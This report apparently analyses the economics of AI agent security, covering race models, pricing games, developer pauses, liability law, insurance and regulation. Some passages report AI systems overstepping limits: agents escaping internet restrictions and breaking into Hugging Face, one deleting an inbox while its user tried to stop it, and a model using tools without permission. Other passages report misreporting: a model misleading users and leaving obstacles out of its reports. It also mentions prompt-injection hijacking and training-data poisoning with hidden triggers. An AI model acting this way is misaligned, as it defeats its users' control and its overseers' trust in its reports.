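In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can compensate by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

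A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and all choose the same s. Each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

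s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes out above 1, every team takes full precautions.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up has no reason to cut corners if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety level to Δ/e. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 60%, and a lead of 0.3 allows only 30%.

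The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 2. At that value, skill can differ between teams by up to twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
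| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge about capability generally make the race more dangerous. But when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

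AI developers are probably closest to the last column, since public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. But the model leaves out customers. It has one race with one winner, and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. In practice, a developer that comes second in business agents still earns billions and can release another AI model within months. A careless developer may also face lawsuits or lose customers while its rivals don't. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to commercial agents, although a leading developer could still have the same reason to cut precautions when a rival is close.

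Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, pointed out that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They also doubted that being first is always an advantage, since companies that arrive later can copy earlier research and learn from their rivals' mistakes. Some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. If so, a developer loses less by taking time to secure its agent.

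### When competition rewards security

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also describe the conditions under which a market rewards safe products. The company must know how safe its product is. Customers must be able to find out too, either before they buy or from later failures, and must care enough to refuse an unsafe product or pay less for it. The company must also expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough that its reputation matters.

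AI agents only partly meet these conditions. Large customers care about security, and the main developers expect to be in business for years. But customers struggle to compare agents' resistance to attack, and a developer may not know about a weakness until someone exploits it. Askell and colleagues added that waiting to learn from failures is a poor substitute for advance information if the failures could be catastrophic.

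They also asked why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulation, industry standards, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs costly to the companies that sell them. On this view, competition does more harm to security when failures cost a developer little.

When the leading agents can all do the job, a developer may need something other than capability to win customers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's November launch figures for GPT-6.2, which suggest that some gaps are already small. On a coding test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored less than 0.5% below GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost. In a ranking of 3D modeling, Astra had an Elo rating of 1,318 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,271, which under the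 usual Elo formula means judges would prefer Astra's work about 57% of the time. An importer that sees so little difference between agents might choose the one less likely to send money to a thief.

Developers have matched each other on security before. Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their offers to customers who wanted zero data retention, and Google's results on prompt injection went from among the worst to the best in about a year. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, although most such measures remain voluntary. These examples don't prove that competition was the cause, since governments and researchers were also pressing for stronger protection.

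Competition for staff may also raise security. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one developer spread to others. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Engineers can judge a developer's security better than most customers can, so competition for staff avoids part of the information problem.

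It is also Amodei's own account of Anthropic's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worried that job candidates might praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic's approach pushes other companies to race toward more powerful AI as well as toward better practices. Amodei partly agrees, saying that his strategy works better for a company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

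### A game with two developers

This example uses invented numbers. Two developers can each afford one more large investment, in either capability or security. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If they choose differently, 70% of buyers prefer the more secure product, but only 60% of those can recognize it. Everyone else buys the more capable product, because capability is easier to see. The developer that chose security therefore gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the market, and its rival gets 58%.

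| | B chooses capability | B chooses security |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses capability | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 58, B earns 42 |
| A chooses security | A earns 42, B earns 58 | A earns 50, B earns 50 |

A earns 8 more by choosing capability, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore choose capability, even though most buyers would prefer security. Each developer earns 50, the same as if both had chosen security, so only buyers are worse off.

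Weak security may also cost the developers money. Suppose a developer that chooses capability loses 5 to emergency repairs and lawsuits. If both choose capability, they now earn 45 each, less than the 50 they would each earn if both chose security. But each still earns more by choosing capability. It earns 45 instead of 42 if the rival also chooses capability, and 53 instead of 50 if the rival chooses security. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because both developers would gain from an agreement that each has a reason to break. A loss of more than 8 would make security the better choice even without an agreement.

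A higher price can also change the result. Suppose that, in the original game, the buyers who recognize the secure product pay 25% more for it. If one developer switches to security while its rival stays with capability, it earns 52.5 instead of 50, so it switches. The rival then earns 58 and has no reason to follow, because even if both could charge the premium, they would earn only 55.25 each, and competition between two secure products would probably reduce the premium. The market ends up with one secure product and one capable one, and each developer would rather sell the capable one.

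The gain from moving is also small. It would disappear if there were an extra cost of 2.5, or if one in 20 of the buyers who prefer security refused to pay the higher price.

A developer that moves alone earns 100 × w × r × (1 + p), where w is the share of buyers who prefer the secure product, r is the share of those who can recognize it and p is the premium they pay. With w at 70%, its earnings depend on r and p as follows:

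| Buyers who can recognize the secure product | Earnings at the same price | Earnings with a 25% premium | Premium needed to earn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28 | 35 | 79% |
| 60% | 42 | 52.5 | 19% |
| 80% | 56 | 70 | None |
| 100% | 70 | 87.5 | None |

Once more than about 71% of these buyers can recognize the secure product, the developer gains by switching to security without charging extra. Its rival then has less than half the market and has to switch too. Better information can make both developers choose security, while a 25% premium alone attracts only one of them. A trusted test that every buyer could read might improve security more than a group of customers willing to pay extra.

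The game assumes that buyers notice the rival's extra capability. If the leading agents are so similar that they don't, the 58% of buyers who aren't choosing on security might split evenly. The developer that moved to security would then earn 42 + 29 = 71, and its rival would have to do the same. This is the best case for competition on quality, but developers' large price cuts suggest that buyers who see little difference between agents may choose the cheaper one.

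### Cheaper rivals and the leader's lead

OpenAI cut the price of its strongest model by 20% when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). InfoCity gives the new price as $8 per million tokens of input, which implies a previous price of $10. If serving those tokens cost OpenAI $5 (an invented figure), its margin would have fallen from $5 to $3, and it would have to sell two-thirds more tokens to earn as much. The real fall may be smaller, because OpenAI's costs may also have dropped and it says the new model uses fewer tokens.

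Open-weight models can push prices down further. Companies that host the same open model compete mainly on price, which limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for work that the open model does equally well. Wang and colleagues concluded that a gap in capability justified the higher cost of closed models. As that gap narrows for a task such as matching invoices, the premium should narrow too. So far, though, few businesses in Ramp's data are leaving the large developers for open models.

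Thinner margins can weaken security even at a developer with plenty of cash. If the developer cares only about profit, it won't buy security that costs more than it returns. Part of that return is the profit from customers who would otherwise leave, which shrinks with the margin. In the earlier example, losing an importer cost the developer $7,200 in future profit. If margins fall by 40%, as in the Astra example, the loss is only $4,320, so the developer has less reason to protect its reputation.

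High profit margins alone haven't ensured good security. Large technology companies such as Google and Apple used their wealth to hire security specialists, and sarahbmyers argues that people came to depend on these companies for protection. After the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software became public, technology companies paid to maintain the software through a joint fund. But in her view, the money came at moments of crisis and was never enough. She thinks large companies have too little incentive to make AI agents as secure as customers need them to be.

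Open models could also give developers of closed models a reason to compete on security. Gray Swan found Nvidia's open model Nemotron far easier to hijack than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If customers saw those results before choosing a model, Google could charge more than the host of an open model, even for simple work. But restrictions on closed models can push customers toward open ones. Hugging Face turned to an open model because commercial ones refused to help it investigate an attack.

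### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is small.

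This is the clearest sign in 2026 that rivals' progress affects a developer's safety commitments, but profit may not have been the only reason. A company that thinks its rivals are less careful may believe that pausing alone would make everyone less safe. In the race model, enmity lowers the leader's precautions whether it comes from that belief or from wanting the sales. Amodei makes a similar argument against a general halt, saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

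Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also reported that it expects to lose to rivals unless it builds AI that can improve itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

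### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

By contrast, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models. By mid-November it had resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

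Fear of lawsuits or new laws is a more plausible reason for these pauses than lost sales. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company and could do so again, but its share of Ramp's customers had held steady after the attack. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Askell and colleagues list a large shared loss like this among the factors that make developers more likely to cooperate.

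OpenAI's own rules also played a part. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards at that level. OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, as Anthropic changed its policy, but a published rule makes it more embarrassing to go ahead without the safeguards.

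OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said in late September that it was holding the model back because the model didn't stay reliably within its authority or report well enough on its work. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) attributed part of the problem to OpenAI's attempt to improve the model by designing it to work more independently and keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission, and it was more likely to mislead users about what it had done.

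Customers would have cared about both faults. To finish paying invoices, an agent might use a manager's password to approve one, then tell the clerk that everything had gone normally. A developer that cared only about profit could therefore have shelved the model to protect its reputation, so OpenAI's motives are hard to separate. Its decision to shelve the model is better evidence that it won't sell a visibly unreliable agent than that it will give up sales to protect people who aren't its customers.

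OpenAI also limited its losses from shelving Astra. According to its release list, it released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the press reported that it had shelved Astra. It advertised Sol as offering nearly the intelligence of Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, and the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the shelving. Origo reported that OpenAI could use the shelved model as a base for further training, so it didn't have to write off all that work.

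GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI released it knowing that its reports left out obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. InfoCity reported that OpenAI also widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests, partly because this was its first public model to reach the High level for speeding up AI development. The delay led to some improvement, but OpenAI still accepted the reporting problem to get a stronger model to market.

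### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before it trained the model. It had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, where they are harder to steal.

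This is stronger evidence of the developer's own judgment because Anthropic acted alone, only weeks after telling investors that falling behind would put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days earlier and claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on complex professional work at a fraction of the cost. A company that cared only about keeping up would have had good reason to train its next model sooner.

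The delay may not have cost Anthropic much, though. It had released Fable 5.2 in November, and smaller research projects continued during the pause. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would have cost about $780 million at the third quarter's rate of sales. Anthropic could easily absorb that, because it had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November. The larger risk was that a rival would use the time to take its customers.

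The announcement also had commercial and political uses. Amodei presented it as a first step toward laws that would require similar precautions from every developer. Such laws would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone, and would probably cost Anthropic less than they would cost a smaller competitor. Hours after the announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

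Critics disagreed about how much the delay achieved. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied that the company sometimes accepts short-term costs to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its security hasn't improved enough by January, when its next model would be six weeks further behind its original schedule.

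## Can liability, insurance and purchasing rules make security pay?

A rule that makes a company bear losses it could have prevented can increase its spending on security, even if customers' preferences stay the same. Ross Anderson gave the example of disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to refund the customer or show that she was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which Anderson blamed on staff who grew careless because nobody took complaints seriously. The two countries differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive.

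The same logic applies to the developer whose escaping agent would cost it $10 million and other companies $40 million. When it counted only its own loss, it spent $607,000 and left a 7.1% risk. If courts made it pay half of the other companies' losses, it would spend about $1.13 million and cut the risk to 4.1%.

### What contracts leave to the customer

Contracts between developers and their customers mostly leave losses with the customer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have capped liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excluded indirect losses such as lost profits. An importer paying $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000 of the $40,000 a thief took. It would also have to show that the developer broke the contract, which is difficult when the developer has not promised any particular resistance to attack.

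The importer has no such protection against claims from its own customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A deployer can therefore owe money for an agent's mistake and be unable to recover it from the developer.

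Raising the cap might change less than expected. In an appendix, Tsoy considers a rule that splits an existing liability between the developer and its deployers. The developer adds its share to the access fee, leaving investment in safety and everyone's profits unchanged. For example, if the developer took over an expected loss of $800 a year from the importer, it would charge about $800 a year more.

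This result depends on deployers knowing how safe the model is. When they don't, liability would give the developer a reason to care about safety that the price doesn't provide. Tsoy also finds that a new liability, for harm that neither company paid for before, usually does raise investment in safety, unless training can't prevent most of the harm. In that case, the cost mainly reduces the profits that pay for safety.

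### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, manufacturers must pay for damage caused by defective products even if they weren't careless, and developers can't remove this liability by contract. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) clarified that the directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

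The directive covers software however the seller supplies it, including over the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Courts must consider cybersecurity when judging whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can't escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale if its own update, or its failure to provide a necessary one, caused the defect. If a hacker exploits a vulnerability, the manufacturer still owes full compensation.

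Victims would struggle to prove what went wrong inside an AI model, so the directive lets courts order the developer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, as Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains. A developer that breaks such a rule risks a fine and makes it easier for victims to win in court.

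But the directive would not cover either of the importer's failures. Only individuals can claim, so the importer can't use it to recover the $40,000. The 20,000 customers whose details leaked couldn't use it either, because it compensates for injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for a leak or for money lost to fraud. They would have to rely on data protection law, and would probably claim against the importer first.

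The directive fits a different kind of accident. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) describes an agent that began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and kept going while she tried to stop it. A European whose agent destroyed private messages could claim under the directive. It is less clear whether the directive covers an inbox that mixes private and work messages. The Legal 500 describes the protected data as data not used professionally, while Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says the directive excludes only data used purely for work. Few people would sue over a lost inbox, though consumer groups can combine claims.

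The law is also taking effect at different times across the EU, because each country has to pass its own version. Until a country does, victims there generally can't use the directive against a private company. By June only Hungary had passed its version, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the old rules unless they are substantially updated. Since developers release new models every few months, this exception should matter less each year.

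*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission withdrew a proposed separate law on AI liability in the second half of 2025, as part of a wider retreat from regulation. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October that software should count as a product, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

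Hugging Face had the most obvious claim against OpenAI but chose not to sue. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), its chief executive instead asked for $100 million of computing power and the full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Companies that depend on each other often settle privately, which may spare the developer from paying the full cost and leaves no ruling for others to follow.

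A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, claiming that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The nonprofit also wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the case meritless.

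California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 incidents. He is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

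A state can sue over harm spread too thinly for any one victim to bother suing. The state's case also covers OpenAI's public assurances that it ran its tests under strict controls. If that part of the case succeeds, developers will have more reason to make only security claims they can support, which would help buyers who rely on those claims.

The possible cost is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each one. If the court counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be $200,000, which OpenAI would barely notice. If it counted a million misled users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. No court has ruled on any of these claims. The lawsuits may have made developers more cautious, but the cost of a breach is still unknown.

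### Developers too small to pay

Liability also works poorly against a company that can't afford the damages. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell explained that such a company has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up worth $2 million runs the same tests as the larger developer and could cause $50 million of damage. Even if the law makes it liable for all of the damage, it can lose only $2 million. It would therefore spend about $216,000 on security and leave a 15.8% risk of escape, five times the 3.2% that would be best for everyone.

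Governments could require developers to carry insurance for the damage they might cause, as many do for drivers. The start-up's insurer would then have $50 million at stake, and would charge more or refuse to cover it if its security was weak.

### Insurance

Insurance could also help the importer, which sees no return on a more secure agent in 98 years out of 100. Its expected loss from theft is $800 a year (2% of $40,000). If an insurer adds 50% for its costs and profit, cover costs $1,200 a year, or $600 with an agent that halves the risk. The safer agent then saves the importer $600 on its insurance bill every year, compared with an expected saving of $400 a year without insurance.

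If the insurer charges every importer the same premium, an importer with full cover has no financial reason to choose the safer agent.

The older cyber insurance market gives mixed evidence about whether prices reflect security. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Some insurers charged a flat rate. Others set the price mainly by a company's revenue or assets, then adjusted it for factors such as past claims and, in some cases, security controls. Insurers asked applicants more about how much sensitive data they held than about their technical defenses. After ransomware losses surged in 2020 and 2021, insurers became stricter, and many refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers can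 therefore raise standards, but they seem to do so after large losses and for protections that are easy to check.

Many insurers have responded to AI by avoiding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. An importer with such an exclusion has to bear any losses caused by its AI agent, which gives it more reason to pay for security if it knows about the exclusion.

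Specialist insurers have begun to fill the gap. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI system and sells a policy that pays out if the system later performs worse than expected. This insures reliability, which the insurer can measure from the customer's records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance with a standard called AIUC-1, which covers security, reliability and data protection and requires repeated testing. The company intends safer AI agents to get better terms.

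These policies are too new to show whether premiums follow actual losses. An insurer covering thousands of importers could find out, because it would have a record of thefts across all of them, which the importers lack. But insurers, like developers offering warranties, could face many claims at once from a single new attack, so they may keep coverage limits low. A $10,000 limit would make the importer's discount for choosing a safer agent much smaller.

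### Purchasing rules

Governments and banks can refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't meet their requirements. US federal agencies generally can't use a cloud service until it passes a security review called FedRAMP. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include certain terms, such as help during incidents and, for important functions, inspection rights and an exit plan. The bank has to get these terms from the AI developer or the cloud company that sells its models. None of these requirements sets a maximum attack success rate for an agent.

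Anthropic's retreat on data retention is the best evidence that large buyers can change a developer's behavior. But banks tend to set requirements for where a developer stores their records, which they can check, and neglect how often an agent obeys a malicious email, which they can't easily check.

Mahmood argues that stronger security would speed the American government's adoption of agents. He cites a finding by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation that security concerns "hinder adoption today" at federal agencies. If he is right, a developer with a more secure agent could win customers who don't yet buy agents, which would be worth more than a small premium from existing customers. His evidence is mostly officials' statements, and he also blames slow adoption on a risk-averse culture, which better security might not change. His employer, the America First Policy Institute,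 is close to the Trump administration and wants agencies to adopt AI quickly.

Mahmood wants the Pentagon to make security a condition of its AI contracts. One of his concerns is model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. Researchers implanted such a trigger in a model with 13 billion parameters using only 250 documents. An ordinary buyer has almost no chance of detecting such a trigger, so a large customer that can inspect a developer's training process could protect smaller customers too.

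The 2026 defense authorization act directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and require its contractors to follow it. Mahmood points out that the act sets no deadline and covers only companies that sell to the Pentagon, which no longer include every leading developer. He proposes that Congress extend minimum standards to all large developers.

Purchasing conditions can also shut out small suppliers. When the Pentagon introduced cybersecurity certification for its contractors, it estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company roughly $100,000, nearly as much as it would cost a large one. That is 5% of a year's revenue for a company with sales of $2 million, but negligible for OpenAI. Strict conditions could therefore leave agencies with a few large suppliers that have less need to compete on security.

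### Mandatory audits and reports

A few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of AI developers' risk management into law, according to Bengio and colleagues. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and an outside auditor but is voluntary and not legally enforceable, NDTV Profit reported.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the largest models, roughly those trained with more than 10^25 calculations, to test them against attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that run them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The possible fine is large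 enough to affect a security budget, but the power is too new to have an enforcement record. The duty to protect models mainly addresses theft and misuse, so it may do little to stop an invoice from hijacking the importer's agent.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software products more broadly. It applies to agents that customers install on their computers, but often not to services that run entirely in the cloud. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, and send more detail within 72 hours. They must also tell affected users. Most of the act's other duties, including building products securely, begin in December 2027.

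US states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Illinois has taken up SB 315, which covers mandatory audits and disclosure.

Research on data breaches gives some reason to think that mandatory disclosure helps. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to notify people whose data had leaked. The laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. Some of this modest reduction may have come from victims protecting themselves after being notified, rather than from companies improving their security.

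Audits can also produce compliance without security. A developer can train its model to pass a required test, and it may move engineers from finding new weaknesses to documenting old ones. Assigning auditors at random, which worked for pollution audits in Gujarat, would make audits less lenient but would not fix an outdated test. A law that requires developers to report actual thefts is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, although it works only if customers and developers can tell when an agent caused a theft.

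### When a weak minimum lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum safety standard could make products less safe. In the paper's simplest model, a developer brings a technology to some level of safety and a deployer then makes it safer. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two companies agree on how to divide it before either invests.

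Suppose the developer and the deployer split revenue equally. With no rule, each improves safety by 0.25, for a total of 0.50, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.40. If the developer does nothing, the deployer must still reach 0.40 to sell anything, so the developer saves all its costs and loses only a little revenue. Safety falls to 0.40, even though the required minimum was below the existing level.

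The table gives the results for several rules, calculated from the paper's formulas with revenue split equally.

| Rule | Developer's improvement | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

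Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety here, and lower ones have no effect. A floor of 0.60 on the deployer raises safety, but the developer still leaves nearly all the work to the deployer and takes all the profit. With suitable floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn a third more than with no rule. Each company wanted the other to do more, but neither could trust the other's promise to do it. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

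Tsoy finds that minimum standards never reduce investment in safety, whether they apply to the developer or to deployers. He attributes his disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their simplified costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. The most important difference is when the companies settle the developer's pay. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer keeps its agreed share of revenue even if it leaves the work to the deployer. In Tsoy's, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that does less can't charge as much.

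Changing the timing in Laufer and colleagues' example removes the backfire. Suppose the deployer keeps the revenue and, after the developer has done its work, they negotiate a flat fee that gives the developer half of the gain. With no rule, the developer improves safety by 0.25 and the deployer brings it to 0.75. Any safety floor on the deployer below 0.75 changes nothing. A floor of 0.90 raises the developer's improvement to 0.30, because each bit of its work now saves the deployer more.

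Commercial agents have features of both economic models. As in Tsoy's model, developers usually set prices after training, and customers who pay by usage can leave. But if customers can't tell how secure an agent is, a developer that cuts its security may not have to cut its price, so Laufer and colleagues' warning is more relevant to prompt injection than to ordinary mistakes. Both economic models imply that a rule is safer if it also covers the developer. The EU's AI Act covers developers of the largest AI models, and the EU's product liability rules can apply to both the company that sells a finished product and the maker of a faulty component.

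Strict rules have a cost in Tsoy's model too. In the earlier example with ten deployers, each had an effective safety of 10 without any rule. A minimum of 12 would make each deployer buy 2 more units of training, which would prevent accidents worth 1.67 to it. The deployer and the developer would together lose 0.33 per deployer, and the developer would bear half of that through lower fees. But if accidents cost the deployers' customers as much as they cost the deployers, each deployer's customers would gain 1.67, five times what the two companies lost.

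At a minimum of 20, the companies would lose 5 per deployer and the customers would gain 5, for no net gain. Some deployers would also stop using AI. If AI saved a deployer 20 before training and accident costs, the two companies would have 2.5 left to share with no rule but would lose 2.5 under this minimum. Nobody has measured these costs for real agents, so a regulator choosing a minimum today can't know whether it is closer to the example's 12 or its 20. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.
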